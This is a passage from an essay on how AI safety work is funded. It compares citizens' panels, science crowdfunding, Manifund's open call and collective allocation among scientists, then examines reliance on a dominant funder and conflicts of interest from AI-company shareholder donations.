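Cities weren't randomly assigned to adopt participatory budgeting. Mayors who cared about poor neighbourhoods were more likely to adopt it and might have built sewers anyway. Both studies adjusted for political and economic differences but couldn't measure a mayor's commitment directly. This concern is greater for the estimate for long-running programmes, because well-run cities are more likely to keep a programme going for eight years.

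Even so, this is better evidence than any participatory foundation has. The explanation is also plausible, since people who live beside an open sewer know where it is and how it affects their children.

In Porto Alegre, the number of delegates a district could elect depended on how many residents came to its meeting, which gave some advantage to associations that could bring many people. *Participation, Activism, and Politics* (Baiocchi, 2001) found that poorer and less educated residents were well represented at the open meetings but less so on the council above them. The Austrian council avoided favouring organised groups by inviting people at random, though people still had to be willing to reply.

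### Who is affected by AI?

The Disability Rights Fund can ask an alliance of disability groups to nominate people. An AI safety funder has no comparable alliance to ask, because AI could affect almost everyone alive and everyone born later. Their interests also conflict. A patient waiting for a new drug may want AI to progress faster, while a translator losing work to it may want slower progress, and both would suffer if an AI system caused a catastrophe.

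AI safety researchers and grantees would be the easiest people to recruit. Their knowledge is useful, and some already choose grants as regrantors. But funders pay them to protect other people, so a panel of researchers would be closer to peer review than to participatory grantmaking, and it would have no special claim to speak for the public.

The EA Forum's donation elections, held in 2023, 2024 and 2025, have the same limitation. According to the forum's *Donation Election (2025)*, users contribute to a shared fund and rank the candidate charities, and the three with the most votes win the money. In 2025, candidates had to publish a post about their funding needs, and only people who already had accounts could vote, which made it harder to win by creating fake accounts. The Centre for Effective Altruism matched only the first $5,000 of donations, so the election was unlikely to change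 what large organisations could do.

The method counts a voter's second choice if her first is eliminated, so supporting an obscure charity doesn't waste her vote. But Tremlett's *Donation Election 2025* (2025) acknowledges that a public leaderboard let people vote tactically. In a *Donation Election discussion thread*, an employee of Animal Charity Evaluators said they ranked the organization first partly because they worked there. Disclosing this was admirable, but it didn't reduce the vote's effect. AI safety groups compete with animal and global health charities in these elections, so the results mostly show which causes forum users favour, not which safety projects are best.

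### What a public panel could decide

A panel of ordinary people could do little to help decide whether a new method for detecting deception in AI models works. Brazilian residents had first-hand experience of bad sanitation, but most people have none of alignment research. Experts could brief the panel, but its members would then mostly be judging which expert sounded more convincing.

The public has a stronger claim to decide questions of value, such as how much risk of catastrophe to accept in exchange for faster medical progress, or how to weigh a small chance of extinction against a likely loss of jobs or political freedom. Funders already answer such questions, usually without asking anyone outside the field. For example, one donor's ratings probably explain much of the gap between the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Freedom and Fairness Tracks in 2025.

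A funder could let a randomly chosen panel divide part of its budget among kinds of harm, then have specialists pick the projects. The Disability Rights Fund works roughly this way, and its committee concentrates on strategy while its program officers concentrate on grants. The two tasks aren't completely separate, though. Someone who fears extinction most might still put more money into protecting jobs if nobody had a good plan for preventing extinction. So the specialists would first have to tell the panel what another $10 million would buy in each area, which could let them steer its decision.

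Future generations can't join a panel. A funder could ask some members to argue on their behalf, but those members would have to guess what future people will want. People who have thought for years about the long-term future may guess better, or they may just be more confident in their guesses.

The choice of experts is probably the biggest practical difficulty. About 40% of the Austrian members who answered the final survey would, at least partly, have liked to hear different experts. An AI safety funder would tend to invite people it already trusts, and the panel might then just endorse the funder's own opinions on the public's behalf. To test this, the funder could convene two panels, let a critic of the field choose the experts for one, and compare how the two divide the money. At the Austrian rate, paying the members of both panels would cost about €720,000.

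## Science crowdfunding: whom the public backs, compared with experts

In science crowdfunding, anyone who reads a public appeal for a research project can help pay for it with their own money, whereas a citizens' panel gives away someone else's. Researchers have studied well over a thousand crowdfunding campaigns, so there is good evidence about which projects donors pick, but far less about what the projects achieved.

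### How a research campaign works

Experiment.com, an American site that opened in 2012, was the largest science crowdfunding site when Sauermann, Franzoni and Shafi studied it in *Crowdfunding scientific research* (2019). A researcher posts a question, a budget and a funding target. Staff check that the question is clear and that the researcher has relevant expertise, and the campaign then usually runs for 30 to 45 days. Donors see a description of the project and the people behind it, often with a video. Some campaigns add endorsements from other scientists or progress reports called "lab notes".

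The site charges donors only if pledges reach the target. LabCritics' *Experiment.com* puts the site's fee at 8% plus payment costs, with no fee if the campaign fails. The all-or-nothing rule protects donors from paying for a partly funded experiment, but it gives researchers a reason to ask for very little.

In Sauermann and colleagues' sample of science crowdfunding campaigns, the median target was $3,500, and the median successful campaign raised $3,105. The average for successful campaigns was $12,652, but only because one campaign to cure Batten disease, a rare illness, raised more than $2.6 million, about 60% of all the money that successful campaigns collected. On average, researchers planned to spend 60% of their budgets on materials, equipment and services, and only 3% on paying themselves.

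In a 2018 guest post for Overleaf, the head of a similar site, Crowd.Science, advised researchers to keep their targets small. Campaigns for up to £3,500 succeeded 83% of the time on the site, and larger targets were much harder to reach. The average pledge was £50, and a campaign was doing well if it attracted 50 supporters at that level and one or two pledges above £1,000.

Donors usually get little in return beyond news of the project. *A Guide to Scientific Crowdfunding* lists T-shirts, mugs and a mention in a paper as typical gifts. *Anatomy of the Crowd4Discovery crowdfunding campaign* (Perlstein, 2013) describes a team that raised $25,460 to find out where amphetamines go inside mouse brain cells and posted its results online as they came in.

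It isn't clear how many crowdfunded projects lead to published papers. Experiment says in its Y Combinator profile that scientists share their results as lab notes and peer-reviewed papers, but it doesn't say how many papers have appeared. Sauermann and colleagues had no data on scientific results and called for research on them. They warn that on sites where people buy a product in advance, many projects deliver late or never. A count of papers would show how many research projects finished, but not whether donors had chosen the best ones.

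### Which campaigns reach their targets

Sauermann and colleagues analysed 725 campaigns that began between May 2012 and August 2015. Donors fully funded 48% of them. By comparison, the US National Science Foundation funded 23% of competitive proposals in 2014, and the NIH funded 16% of new research applications in 2015, though their grants were much larger.

| Lead researcher | Campaigns that reached their target |
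|---|---|
| Student below doctoral level | 61% |
| Associate or full professor | 33% |
| Woman | 57% |
| Man | 43% |

Students succeeded partly because they asked for less money. But after adjusting for the funding target, scientific field, region and several other factors, Sauermann and colleagues found that students' odds of success were still nearly three times those of senior professors. Women's odds were about one and a half times men's.

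Donors may enjoy helping someone at the start of a career, or students may work harder on their campaigns. Professors may also turn to the public with ideas that ordinary funders have already rejected. If so, donors' reluctance to back them could reflect good judgement.

Listing a researcher's specific papers had no clear relationship with whether a campaign reached its target. Campaigns that only mentioned or linked to a publication record had about half the odds of success of those that mentioned no papers. Journalists seemed to respond differently, since campaigns that listed one or two papers had almost four times the odds of press coverage.

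Presentation was more closely tied to success. Campaigns that posted lab notes before closing had almost four times the odds of success, and those with an endorsement had 2.7 times the odds. Campaigns with videos or small rewards also succeeded more often. These are only correlations, and an energetic researcher with a good project is probably more likely both to do these things and to succeed. Researchers who wrote more about risk and uncertainty did no worse than others, so they had little reason to hide the chance of failure.

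Other studies have had broadly similar results. Hopp, Ooms and colleagues (2025), in *Attuning Signals in Scientific Crowdfunding*, examined 1,815 campaigns and found that visual cues and gender signals strongly predicted success. Visible expert support could also help. EASE's *Scientific crowdfunding projects* (2016) summarises a study of 371 projects on English- and German-language sites, in which pictures and humour were associated with success. Donors can learn little from a funny video about whether an experiment is worth doing, so this looks like popularity bias, although it favours likeable newcomers rather than famous professors.

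### Friends, family and strangers

Sauermann and colleagues interviewed Experiment's leaders and people who had run campaigns, and concluded that the researcher's friends and family make up more than half of a typical campaign's backers.

In *To Crowdfund Research, Scientists Must Build an Audience for Their Work*, Byrnes, Ranganathan and colleagues (2014) tested how much these ties matter. They organised the #SciFund Challenge, three rounds of campaigns in 2011 and 2012, mostly in ecology and conservation. It raised $252,811 for 159 projects from about 3,900 donors. Only 37% reached their targets, but researchers kept whatever they raised.

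When Byrnes and colleagues asked the researchers what had helped, allowing several answers, 36% named gifts from family and friends, 36% named personal networks, and only 7% named the social relevance of the project. In the first round, a researcher gained about one donor for every 53 Facebook friends, and each donor brought in about $54. In the later rounds, each person emailed was associated with about 1.7 extra visits to the project's page.

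It is hard to raise a salary this way. Before reaching their targets, first-round projects gained about one donor per 108 page views. At that rate, a researcher who wanted $100,000 would need roughly 1,850 donors and 200,000 page views. The most popular project in that round had 38,131 page views, and the median was 1,070.

A researcher's friends know whether she is honest and finishes what she starts. Experiment's leaders think that relying on friends for the first pledges protects donors against fraud, since a swindler would be unlikely to ask his own friends for money. But friends seldom know whether her study is more valuable than someone else's, so a student's success in reaching her target may mainly show that 30 people like her.

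### Early gifts attract later ones

Potential donors can see how much a campaign has raised, and they are more likely to give if others already have. *Unique online experiments find success really does breed success* describes a test of this on Kickstarter, a general crowdfunding site. The researchers chose 200 new projects with no backers and donated to 100 of them. Of the projects that received a donation, 70% later attracted other donors, compared with 39% of the rest. Doubling the donation did not double the effect.

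Donors may have taken the first gift as a sign of quality. An all-or-nothing target also gives them a sensible reason to prefer projects that already have money, because their own pledge is more likely to decide whether the project reaches its target. *Financing the cultural and creative industries through crowdfunding* cites Kuppuswamy and Bayus, who found that Kickstarter backers give mostly in the first and last weeks and that projects become more likely to succeed as they approach their goals.

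Petitions can help separate these explanations, since many have no such threshold. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues posted 400 petitions online with different numbers of initial signatures. The more signatures a petition started with, the more people went on to sign it. An earlier experiment with 200 petitions had found no significant effect, perhaps because it was too small.

The #SciFund data also suggest that donors copy one another. In the first round, a project needed 21 page views per new donor after it had reached its target, compared with 108 before. Those later donors can't have been trying to save the project from failure. However, people who visit a successful project may already be more willing to give, and the difference was smaller in the next two rounds.

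Donors copying one another is a serious problem for anyone hoping to learn from a crowd's choices. The jury theorem implies that a hundred donors are much better evidence than one only if they judge separately. If a parent's early gift persuades a few strangers to give, and their gifts persuade others, the final total may be weak evidence of the research's quality.

### Theatre backers and theatre experts

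In *Wisdom or Madness?*, Mollick and Nanda compared the crowd's choices directly with those of experts. They studied theatre projects on Kickstarter because they thought popular and expert taste might differ greatly there, and asked a panel of national experts to judge the proposals.

The crowd and the experts agreed to a significant extent. When they disagreed, the crowd was far more likely to have funded a project that the experts might have rejected than to have passed over one that the experts might have funded. Mollick and Nanda found no differences in outcomes between the projects that only the crowd had chosen and those that the experts also liked.

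Mollick and Nanda's result is some of the best evidence that a second set of judges can fund good projects the first set would reject. An artist who can go to either an arts council or the public benefits from the "either" rule in the earlier two-judge example, under which a project is funded if either judge approves it. That rule also funds more bad projects, but the result suggests that the crowd's additional picks weren't noticeably worse.

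The comparison can't show what the crowd missed, though, because a play that experts would have funded but Kickstarter users ignored may never have been staged. Theatre is also an unusually favourable case for crowdfunding, because the backers are potential theatregoers. A play that many people pay to see has already achieved part of its purpose, but public demand for a mathematical proof doesn't make it correct. Mollick and Nanda think crowdfunding is particularly useful where the crowd will use the result.

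### Making every scientist a funder

A crowd of scientists would know more than a crowd of friends and strangers. Bollen, Crandall and colleagues (2013), in *Collective allocation of science funding*, proposed giving every qualified scientist the same basic sum each year and requiring each of them to pass on a fixed share of their income to other scientists. Nobody would write or review proposals. If B is the basic sum and F is the share that everyone must pass on, the rules are:

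income this year = B + gifts from other scientists last year

gifts made this year = F × income this year

Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tess each get $100,000 a year and must pass on half of their income. Ruth and Sam both think Tess does the best work, so they each give their half to her. Tess splits her half equally between them.

| | Ruth | Sam | Tess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income in year 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
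| Income in year 2 | $125,000 | $125,000 | $200,000 |
| Income in year 3 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $225,000 |
| Income once it settles | $167,000 | $167,000 | $267,000 |
| Left for own research | $83,000 | $83,000 | $133,000 |

The attraction is the time saved on applications. *Rethinking Resource Allocation in Science* (Bollen, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that European researchers spent €1.4 billion worth of time on failed applications to one programme, which distributed €5.5 billion. It also cites a Canadian calculation that preparing one application cost about C$40,000, so it would have cost less to give every qualified researcher a C$30,000 grant.

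The 2013 team simulated the scheme with 37 million papers and 867,872 scientists, assuming that scientists would give to the people they cited, in proportion to how often they cited them. When everyone passed on half of what they received, a few scientists received a great deal and most received little, much as under the real system. For the 65,610 scientists the team matched to actual grants from the NIH and the National Science Foundation, the correlation between simulated and real funding was 0.27.

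Bollen and colleagues call the two sets of results highly similar, but their correlation is 0.27, so one explains only about 7% of the variation in the other. Errors in matching names probably lowered the correlation. Even a perfect match would only show that the scheme cheaply reproduces the results of peer review, which is poor at ranking good proposals. Scientists also cite people for reasons unrelated to who needs money, and they give up no money when they do.

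The simulation also left out cheating. If Ruth and Sam agree to give only to each other, while Tess still divides her gifts between them, Ruth and Sam each end up with $125,000 for their own research. Tess's share falls from $133,000 to $50,000, although everyone still thinks she is the best scientist.

The same trick works in a large field. A scientist who receives no gifts has $50,000 left for her research. If two such scientists pass all their gifts to each other, each has $100,000, the average for the whole system. If the compulsory share rises to 80%, a scientist who receives no gifts keeps only $20,000, but each member of the colluding pair still keeps $100,000. Raising the share would therefore let scientists reward good work more strongly, but it would also increase the reward for colluding.

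Bollen and colleagues suggest keeping gifts secret and banning them between close collaborators, between supervisors and their students, and between people at the same institution. The 2019 version adds software to detect circles of donors. These rules might work across all of a country's scientists, but in AI safety, where a few organisations employ many of the researchers, they would exclude a large share of the people who know each project well.

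Favoring famous scientists is harder to police because it breaks no rule. A scientist who receives more money must give away more, so well-known scientists would have the most influence over everyone else's funding. According to the 2019 paper, the scheme could encourage "salesmanship" at the expense of careful thought. The paper's main remedy for inequality is to lower the share scientists must give away, which spreads money more evenly but makes it harder to give an exceptional scientist much more than an ordinary one.

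### Public appeals for AI safety projects

The closest equivalent to Experiment.com in AI safety is Manifund's open call, which Manifund staff have described as "Kickstarter for charitable projects". In 2023, it received 150 project submissions across AI safety and other causes. About 40 individual donors with no formal role at Manifund gave a total of $95,000, less than 5% of the grant money that went through the site that year.

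The average donor gave roughly $2,400, compared with about $65 in the #SciFund Challenge. People who can give that much to such specialised projects are seldom casual visitors. The biggest individual gift was $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who maintained TransformerLens, a software package for studying how AI models work internally. A regrantor gave him another $25,000, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had recommended him highly. The donor could judge Bloom by his strong track record and by expert opinion, which is more than most of Experiment's donors have to go on.

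The listings seem to have been more useful for finding projects than for raising money from the public. Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, spent half of his regranting budget on projects from the open call, including Neuronpedia. But screening applications was a constant burden for the staff, who rated the programme 6 out of 10.

Manifund's later figures show that other donors rarely add much to a large regrant. The figures cover only money raised through Manifund for the eight projects that received the most from regrantors in the 2025 cycle.

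| Project | From regrantors | From others |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | $365,000 | $0 |
| Lyptus Research, a new AI safety group in Sydney | $150,000 | $0 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $135,000 | $103,000 |
| Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers | $115,000 | $20,000 |
| Film about people losing control to AI | $100,000 | $0 |
| AI Digest, which explains AI through demonstrations | $97,000 | $1,000 |
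| Research on acausal interactions between AI systems | $80,000 | $0 |
| Asterisk AI Blogging Fellowship | $70,000 | $0 |

Lightcone received about 83% of the money from others. Like the theatre projects, it has a large audience that already uses what it makes. Apart Research, in second place, had warned in its appeal that its funding would end in June 2025. The rest raised almost nothing beyond their regrants. Some may not have needed more, and the table leaves out any project that small donors funded without much help from regrantors. Still, according to Manifund's listing, Lyptus, a new research group, got all of its money from one regrantor.

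Manifund has also tried to give small backers a reason to look for neglected projects. In a 2023 round for forecasting projects, people could buy shares in a project and profit if it later won part of a $30,000 prize pool. This is a form of retroactive funding, in which donors pay for work after seeing its results. The payments went smoothly for 20 projects, but Manifund saw little sign that investors were searching for good projects or helping them. Its staff thought the sums might be too small, and results came slowly. Backers of alignment theory would probably have to wait much longer.

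Some lessons from science crowdfunding should apply to AI safety. Theorists mostly need salaries, which donors on Experiment rarely pay, and the $95,000 that Manifund's individual donors gave in 2023 might have supported one researcher for a year. Individual donors can also copy Manifund's regrantors, who sometimes copy one another. This would make the donors less independent of the experts than their separate gifts suggest.

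The findings about publications and humour are less likely to carry over, since donors who work in the field can read a researcher's earlier papers or ask someone who has. The theatre result is the least relevant to theoretical work. Bloom sent his regrantor monthly updates, which can show that a researcher is working hard and producing useful software. Such updates would be much weaker evidence that a new theory of alignment is correct or will make a future AI system safer.

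Public appeals therefore suit small costs that a donor can check, such as computing time for a pilot experiment or a month's work on a tool that people already use. They still need screening for harm. In the campaigns that Sauermann and colleagues studied, some researchers said that conventional funders would not support certain projects, one of which involved molecules that can cause mutations in humans. A campaign that needs hundreds of small pledges at least requires many people to approve, but a $5,000 AI safety project may need only two donors of the kind Manifund attracts.

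## Dependence on funders and on AI-company money

A donor can restrict money or stop giving it, no matter who chooses the grants. A few donors have paid for most AI safety work so far, and much of the future funding may come from people who own shares in the companies the field studies.

### One large funder or two

In July 2026 Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, argued that two funders the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one funder twice as big. He thinks a field relies too heavily on a funder if nobody else could become the main supporter of that funder's grantees when it left. By that standard, he says, many of Coefficient's grantees are in trouble.

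Whether such a grantee survives can depend on one program officer's uncertain judgement. A scandal or a fall in one donor's wealth can also damage a whole field, as FTX did, although it supplied only a small part of the money. Lewars adds that a dominant funder influences which projects people propose, and that colleagues in one office are worse at correcting one another than people in separate organisations. He also thinks few funders are good at making both $100,000 grants to new groups and $100 million grants to established ones.

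He concedes that senior grantmakers are scarce, so a new foundation would probably hire some of Coefficient's, and it might have the same blind spots if it recruited from the same circle. He also accepts that its staff would make worse grants at first, and that two funders would duplicate overheads and sometimes pay for the same project twice.

Lewars also accepts that an extra funder might back a harmful project that the others had turned down. He replies that there would be fewer than fifteen large funders and that they could compare their assessments of a project. Nearly all the protection would have to come from comparing assessments, because having so few funders would give little protection by itself. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, one person acting alone went ahead with a harmful project 16% of the time, but the chance that at least one of fifteen would do so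 is over 90%.

Lewars runs an advisory firm and a global health fund, both of which could gain if donors spread their money around, and he told readers to discount his advice accordingly. His interest is a good reason to doubt his optimism about new funders, but a weaker reason to doubt that relying on one funder is risky, which Coefficient also acknowledges. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

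### Do grantees change their plans?

Lewars says he has been in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. This is first-hand evidence that grantees consider the funder's opinion, which is sensible for a group that gets most of its budget from one source. He doesn't say that any of them dropped a plan because of what Coefficient might think.

A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* wrote that even after FTX crashed, he was reluctant to insult Sam Bankman-Fried in case he became powerful again, and that this sometimes made him too cautious. The essay also quotes a second-hand claim from a 2022 post that people had pretended to care about a cause to get grants.

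There is testimony that money affects what people say, but no documented case here of an AI safety group changing its research to please Coefficient. Such cases would be hard to find, because grantees would have little reason to admit to them publicly. An anonymous survey could ask grantees whether they had abandoned a project or softened a conclusion because of a funder. The financial harm from losing a dominant donor is much better documented. FTX's grantees, for example, lost salaries and university places.

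### What Coefficient's main donor will not fund

Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, can decline whole categories of the grants that Coefficient recommends. Around the start of 2025, a senior member of Coefficient's AI policy staff said that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. He called the boundaries fuzzy and thought they might shift. Good Ventures still funded groups that worked with Republicans, and his team sent other conservative proposals to different donors.

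He also thought that good conservative proposals were scarce, not money, because millions of dollars were available for them. This may be true, but the two explanations are hard to separate, because a conservative who expects the field's largest donor to say no is less likely to start an organisation, and the staff then see few proposals. The gap could matter a great deal when Republicans hold power in Washington.

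Almost every grant that Coefficient's approvers accept is funded. This doesn't show how much the donor's limits matter, because staff who know the limits can avoid recommending grants that would break them.

Coefficient estimates that it can offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. If money were the only constraint, Good Ventures could move funds from its weakest grants to these better ones until the gap closed. A lasting gap suggests that something else prevents this, such as the donor's preferences or a recipient's need for independence. SaferAI, for example, can't take Coefficient's money.

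If the estimate is right, it supports Lewars's case for a second large funder, provided that the second funder's donor doesn't avoid the same subjects as the first. Otherwise, the best of these grants would still go unfunded.

### What AI-company shareholders have promised

Lewars thinks the only donors who could give as much as Good Ventures are the OpenAI Foundation, the trust that helps govern Anthropic, and the founders of AI companies. The obvious way to rely less on Coefficient is therefore to take more money tied to AI companies.

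Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of giving: the founders, the employees and a fund that the company owns. The table values their holdings at $87.64 a share, the closing price on November 23.

| Source | Value | How firm the commitment is |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders, who pledged 80% of their shares | $118B | voluntary and revocable |
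| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74B | Anthropic has contributed the shares but owns the fund and has set no timetable |
| Employees' pledged shares | $21B | final once the shares reach a charity or donor-advised fund |
| Anthropic's match of employees' gifts | $49B | follows rates in a plan that Anthropic filed with regulators |

The employee figures start from an estimate by TechCrunch, a technology news site. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the share-matching scheme, in which the company adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving employees and one for each given by newer employees. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some of the founders' shares may stay locked up until November 2027.

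The largest pledge is also the weakest, because the founders can still change their minds and have not decided when they will give or to whom. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". But he thinks AI donors' sense of danger and promise should make them act faster than earlier donors did.

Anthropic still controls the shares it has set aside for its Public Benefit Fund. According to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic set up the fund as a wholly owned company instead of a charity so that it could give in different ways. Anthropic may add another 2% of its shares each time its value rises by half above a baseline, but the board decides whether to do so. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not disclosed who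 would oversee the fund or receive its support.

OpenAI is not publicly listed yet, but it was reportedly valued at $1.25 trillion in November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, held an interest worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in equity and the rest in rights to more shares (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*).

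These assets already belong to a charity, so no founder can withdraw them. But the foundation gave only about $41 million in 2025, or one dollar for every $4,000 it held. It has since approved $1 billion in grant commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026).

Most of this wealth will probably go to other causes. Anthropic's main example of a use for its fund is helping workers displaced by AI, and the company says it will keep its own safety research in-house. Even so, a small share would greatly increase funding for AI safety. If Anthropic's founders, employees and fund gave 5% of the $262 billion in the table to AI safety over ten years, they would give about $1.3 billion a year, more than Coefficient expects to give in 2026.

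### When shareholders pay for oversight

Some AI safety groups test whether companies' models are dangerous, and others propose laws that could reduce the companies' profits. If these groups depend on donations from the companies' shareholders, they may hesitate to reach conclusions that would cost their donors money.

Shareholders could also influence the field without making anyone hesitate to speak. They could fund the groups they sincerely agree with, so that groups willing to work with AI companies grow and groups that want to halt AI development don't. Hiding donors' names might help a nervous evaluator speak freely, but it wouldn't change which evaluators get funded.

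A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* describes how one client's job at an AI company could affect a grant adviser's recommendations to all clients. The adviser might stop recommending campaigns for a pause in AI development, because the client at the AI company could feel that his own gifts were freeing up other people's money for those campaigns.

Grantmakers have close personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes his move from leading research on AI risk at the foundation to helping design the character of Anthropic's AI model. Some of Manifund's most successful regrantors also work at Anthropic.

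Some funders also have financial ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor. A spokesperson said he and Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. The transfer deals with their own conflict of interest but may have given the nonprofit one. Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

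Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the kinds of nonprofit that might do the reviewing.

Possible recipients have very different rules:

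- METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It says it is usually stricter in practice and has turned donations down.
- The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses gifts from companies that build the most advanced AI and from their employees.
- Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies.
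- The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from these companies' employees when Transformer asked about them in March 2026.

Founders who give away shares can still have conflicts of interest. Under the plan in Anthropic's filing, the founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A founder could give away 98% of his shares and still help decide how to cast those votes (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). A separate trust can appoint most of the board, which limits what the votes can achieve.

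The OpenAI Foundation's conflict of interest is harder to avoid. Almost all of its known assets are financial stakes in OpenAI, so if a grantee's research led regulators to block OpenAI's best model, the foundation would have less money for future grants.

The accusations so far go beyond the evidence. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to pause AI development, said Coefficient refused to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient's staff could also have refused because they thought the campaign would fail or backfire, and outsiders can't tell the reason from a rejection.

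Coefficient's staff once answered similar complaints with a list of employees and grantees who had publicly criticised AI companies. Readers found mistakes in the list, such as the inclusion of journalists whose publication had never received money from Coefficient. The correct entries show that grantees can criticise AI companies, but not how much more criticism there would have been with other donors.

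### How company money affects medical research

The evidence from medicine is better because researchers have compared thousands of studies with different funders. In a 2017 Cochrane review of 75 papers, Lundh and colleagues found that studies sponsored by the maker of a drug or device were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that it worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

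The sponsored studies were no worse on most standard measures of quality, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. The bias may therefore come from what researchers choose to test, what they compare it with and how they interpret the results. In AI safety, an evaluator could similarly run excellent tests of whether a model helps people make weapons but never ask whether the company should have trained it.

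A 2010 study of registered drug trials by Bourgeois and colleagues offers the closest comparison to a donor-funded nonprofit. Among trials funded by nonprofits and similar organisations, about 85% had positive results if companies had also contributed, compared with 61% if they hadn't. Companies may have picked the trials most likely to succeed, so bias may not explain the whole gap.

Personal financial ties are also associated with opinions. In 1998 Stelfox and colleagues studied articles on calcium-channel blockers, heart drugs whose safety doctors were disputing, and found that 96% of authors who supported the drugs had financial ties to the manufacturers, compared with 60% of neutral authors and 37% of critics. This doesn't show whether the ties or the opinions came first, because a company would naturally hire doctors who already liked its drug. The same uncertainty applies to AI donors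 who support researchers they agree with.

Tobacco research is an extreme example of the problem. Also in 1998, Barnes and Bero examined 106 reviews of research on passive smoking. Of the reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the other reviews.

Lundh's figures are the most reasonable starting point. Suppose an independent evaluator would wrongly approve 30 of every 100 dangerous models. If shareholder money affected its conclusions as much as sponsorship affects conclusions in medicine, it would approve about 40. Nobody could detect this change in a single report, but it would matter a great deal if one wrong approval could lead to a catastrophe.

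The effect of an ordinary donation is probably smaller. A drug company often designs the trial and controls the data, while an employee who gives to an evaluator's general budget doesn't choose its tests. But medicine has trial registers and regulators who can demand the data. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that no standards existed for placing evaluators inside an AI company when Anthropic agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture to do so. Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

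### Three replies

One reply is that AI-company donors disagree with one another and with their employers. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that OpenAI employees sided with Anthropic, a direct competitor, in their political donations. This is good evidence that staff don't simply give as their bosses would like. Anthropic employees' donations to candidates who support AI safety laws are weaker evidence, because Anthropic supports such candidates too.

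People in the field also criticise Anthropic despite their ties to it. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that the company is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that METR has questioned the method behind Anthropic's risk report. But METR refuses money from AI companies, so its example doesn't show what an evaluator could do while taking that money.

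Tallinn's giving is a better counterexample. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators recommended $1.6 million for MIRI, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and he was the round's only funder. An investor in an AI company can evidently support people who would shut down its main project. But we can't infer from one donor what thousands of employees will do. They could change the field if they shared even a mild dislike of the same few groups.

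Defenders also point to donor-advised funds, in which a donor gives money or shares to a sponsoring charity and later recommends where it should go. The donor can't take the gift back, and the recipient need not learn the donor's name. This could make recipients less afraid of offending the donor. But the donor still picks the recipients, and in a field this small, people may guess where an anonymous $5 million came from. The funds also have no annual payout requirement, so the money may arrive late.

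The last reply is that governments pay for some of the work. In principle this is the best protection, because officials' savings don't depend on an AI company's share price. But the amounts are still small, and not all the money in government programmes is public. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the UK-led Alignment Project's £27 million.

### Many choosers, one source

Adding regrantors or S-process recommenders can't protect grantees if a donor leaves. Suppose a group gets half its budget through each of two grantmakers, and each donor has a 5% chance of ending its funding in a given year.

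| Arrangement | Loses everything | Loses half | Loses nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two grantmakers, same donor | 5% | 0% | 95% |
| Two grantmakers, two independent donors | 0.25% | 9.5% | 90.25% |
| Two grantmakers, two donors who always stop together | 5% | 0% | 95% |

The average loss is the same in every row, but the group with independent donors is 20 times less likely to lose everything. If it loses half its budget, it can survive by cutting back or raising more money.

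AI safety looks more like the other two rows than its long list of funders suggests. Moskovitz, for example, funds both Coefficient and nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round. New foundations set up by Anthropic's founders and employees would have different staff, but their wealth would still depend on Anthropic's share price. A $1 change in that price changes the total in the earlier table by about $3 billion.

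Donors can reduce this risk by selling their shares early and holding other investments. That also weakens their financial reason to protect the company. Selling doesn't change their friendships or their opinions about AI, and employees who sell still work there.

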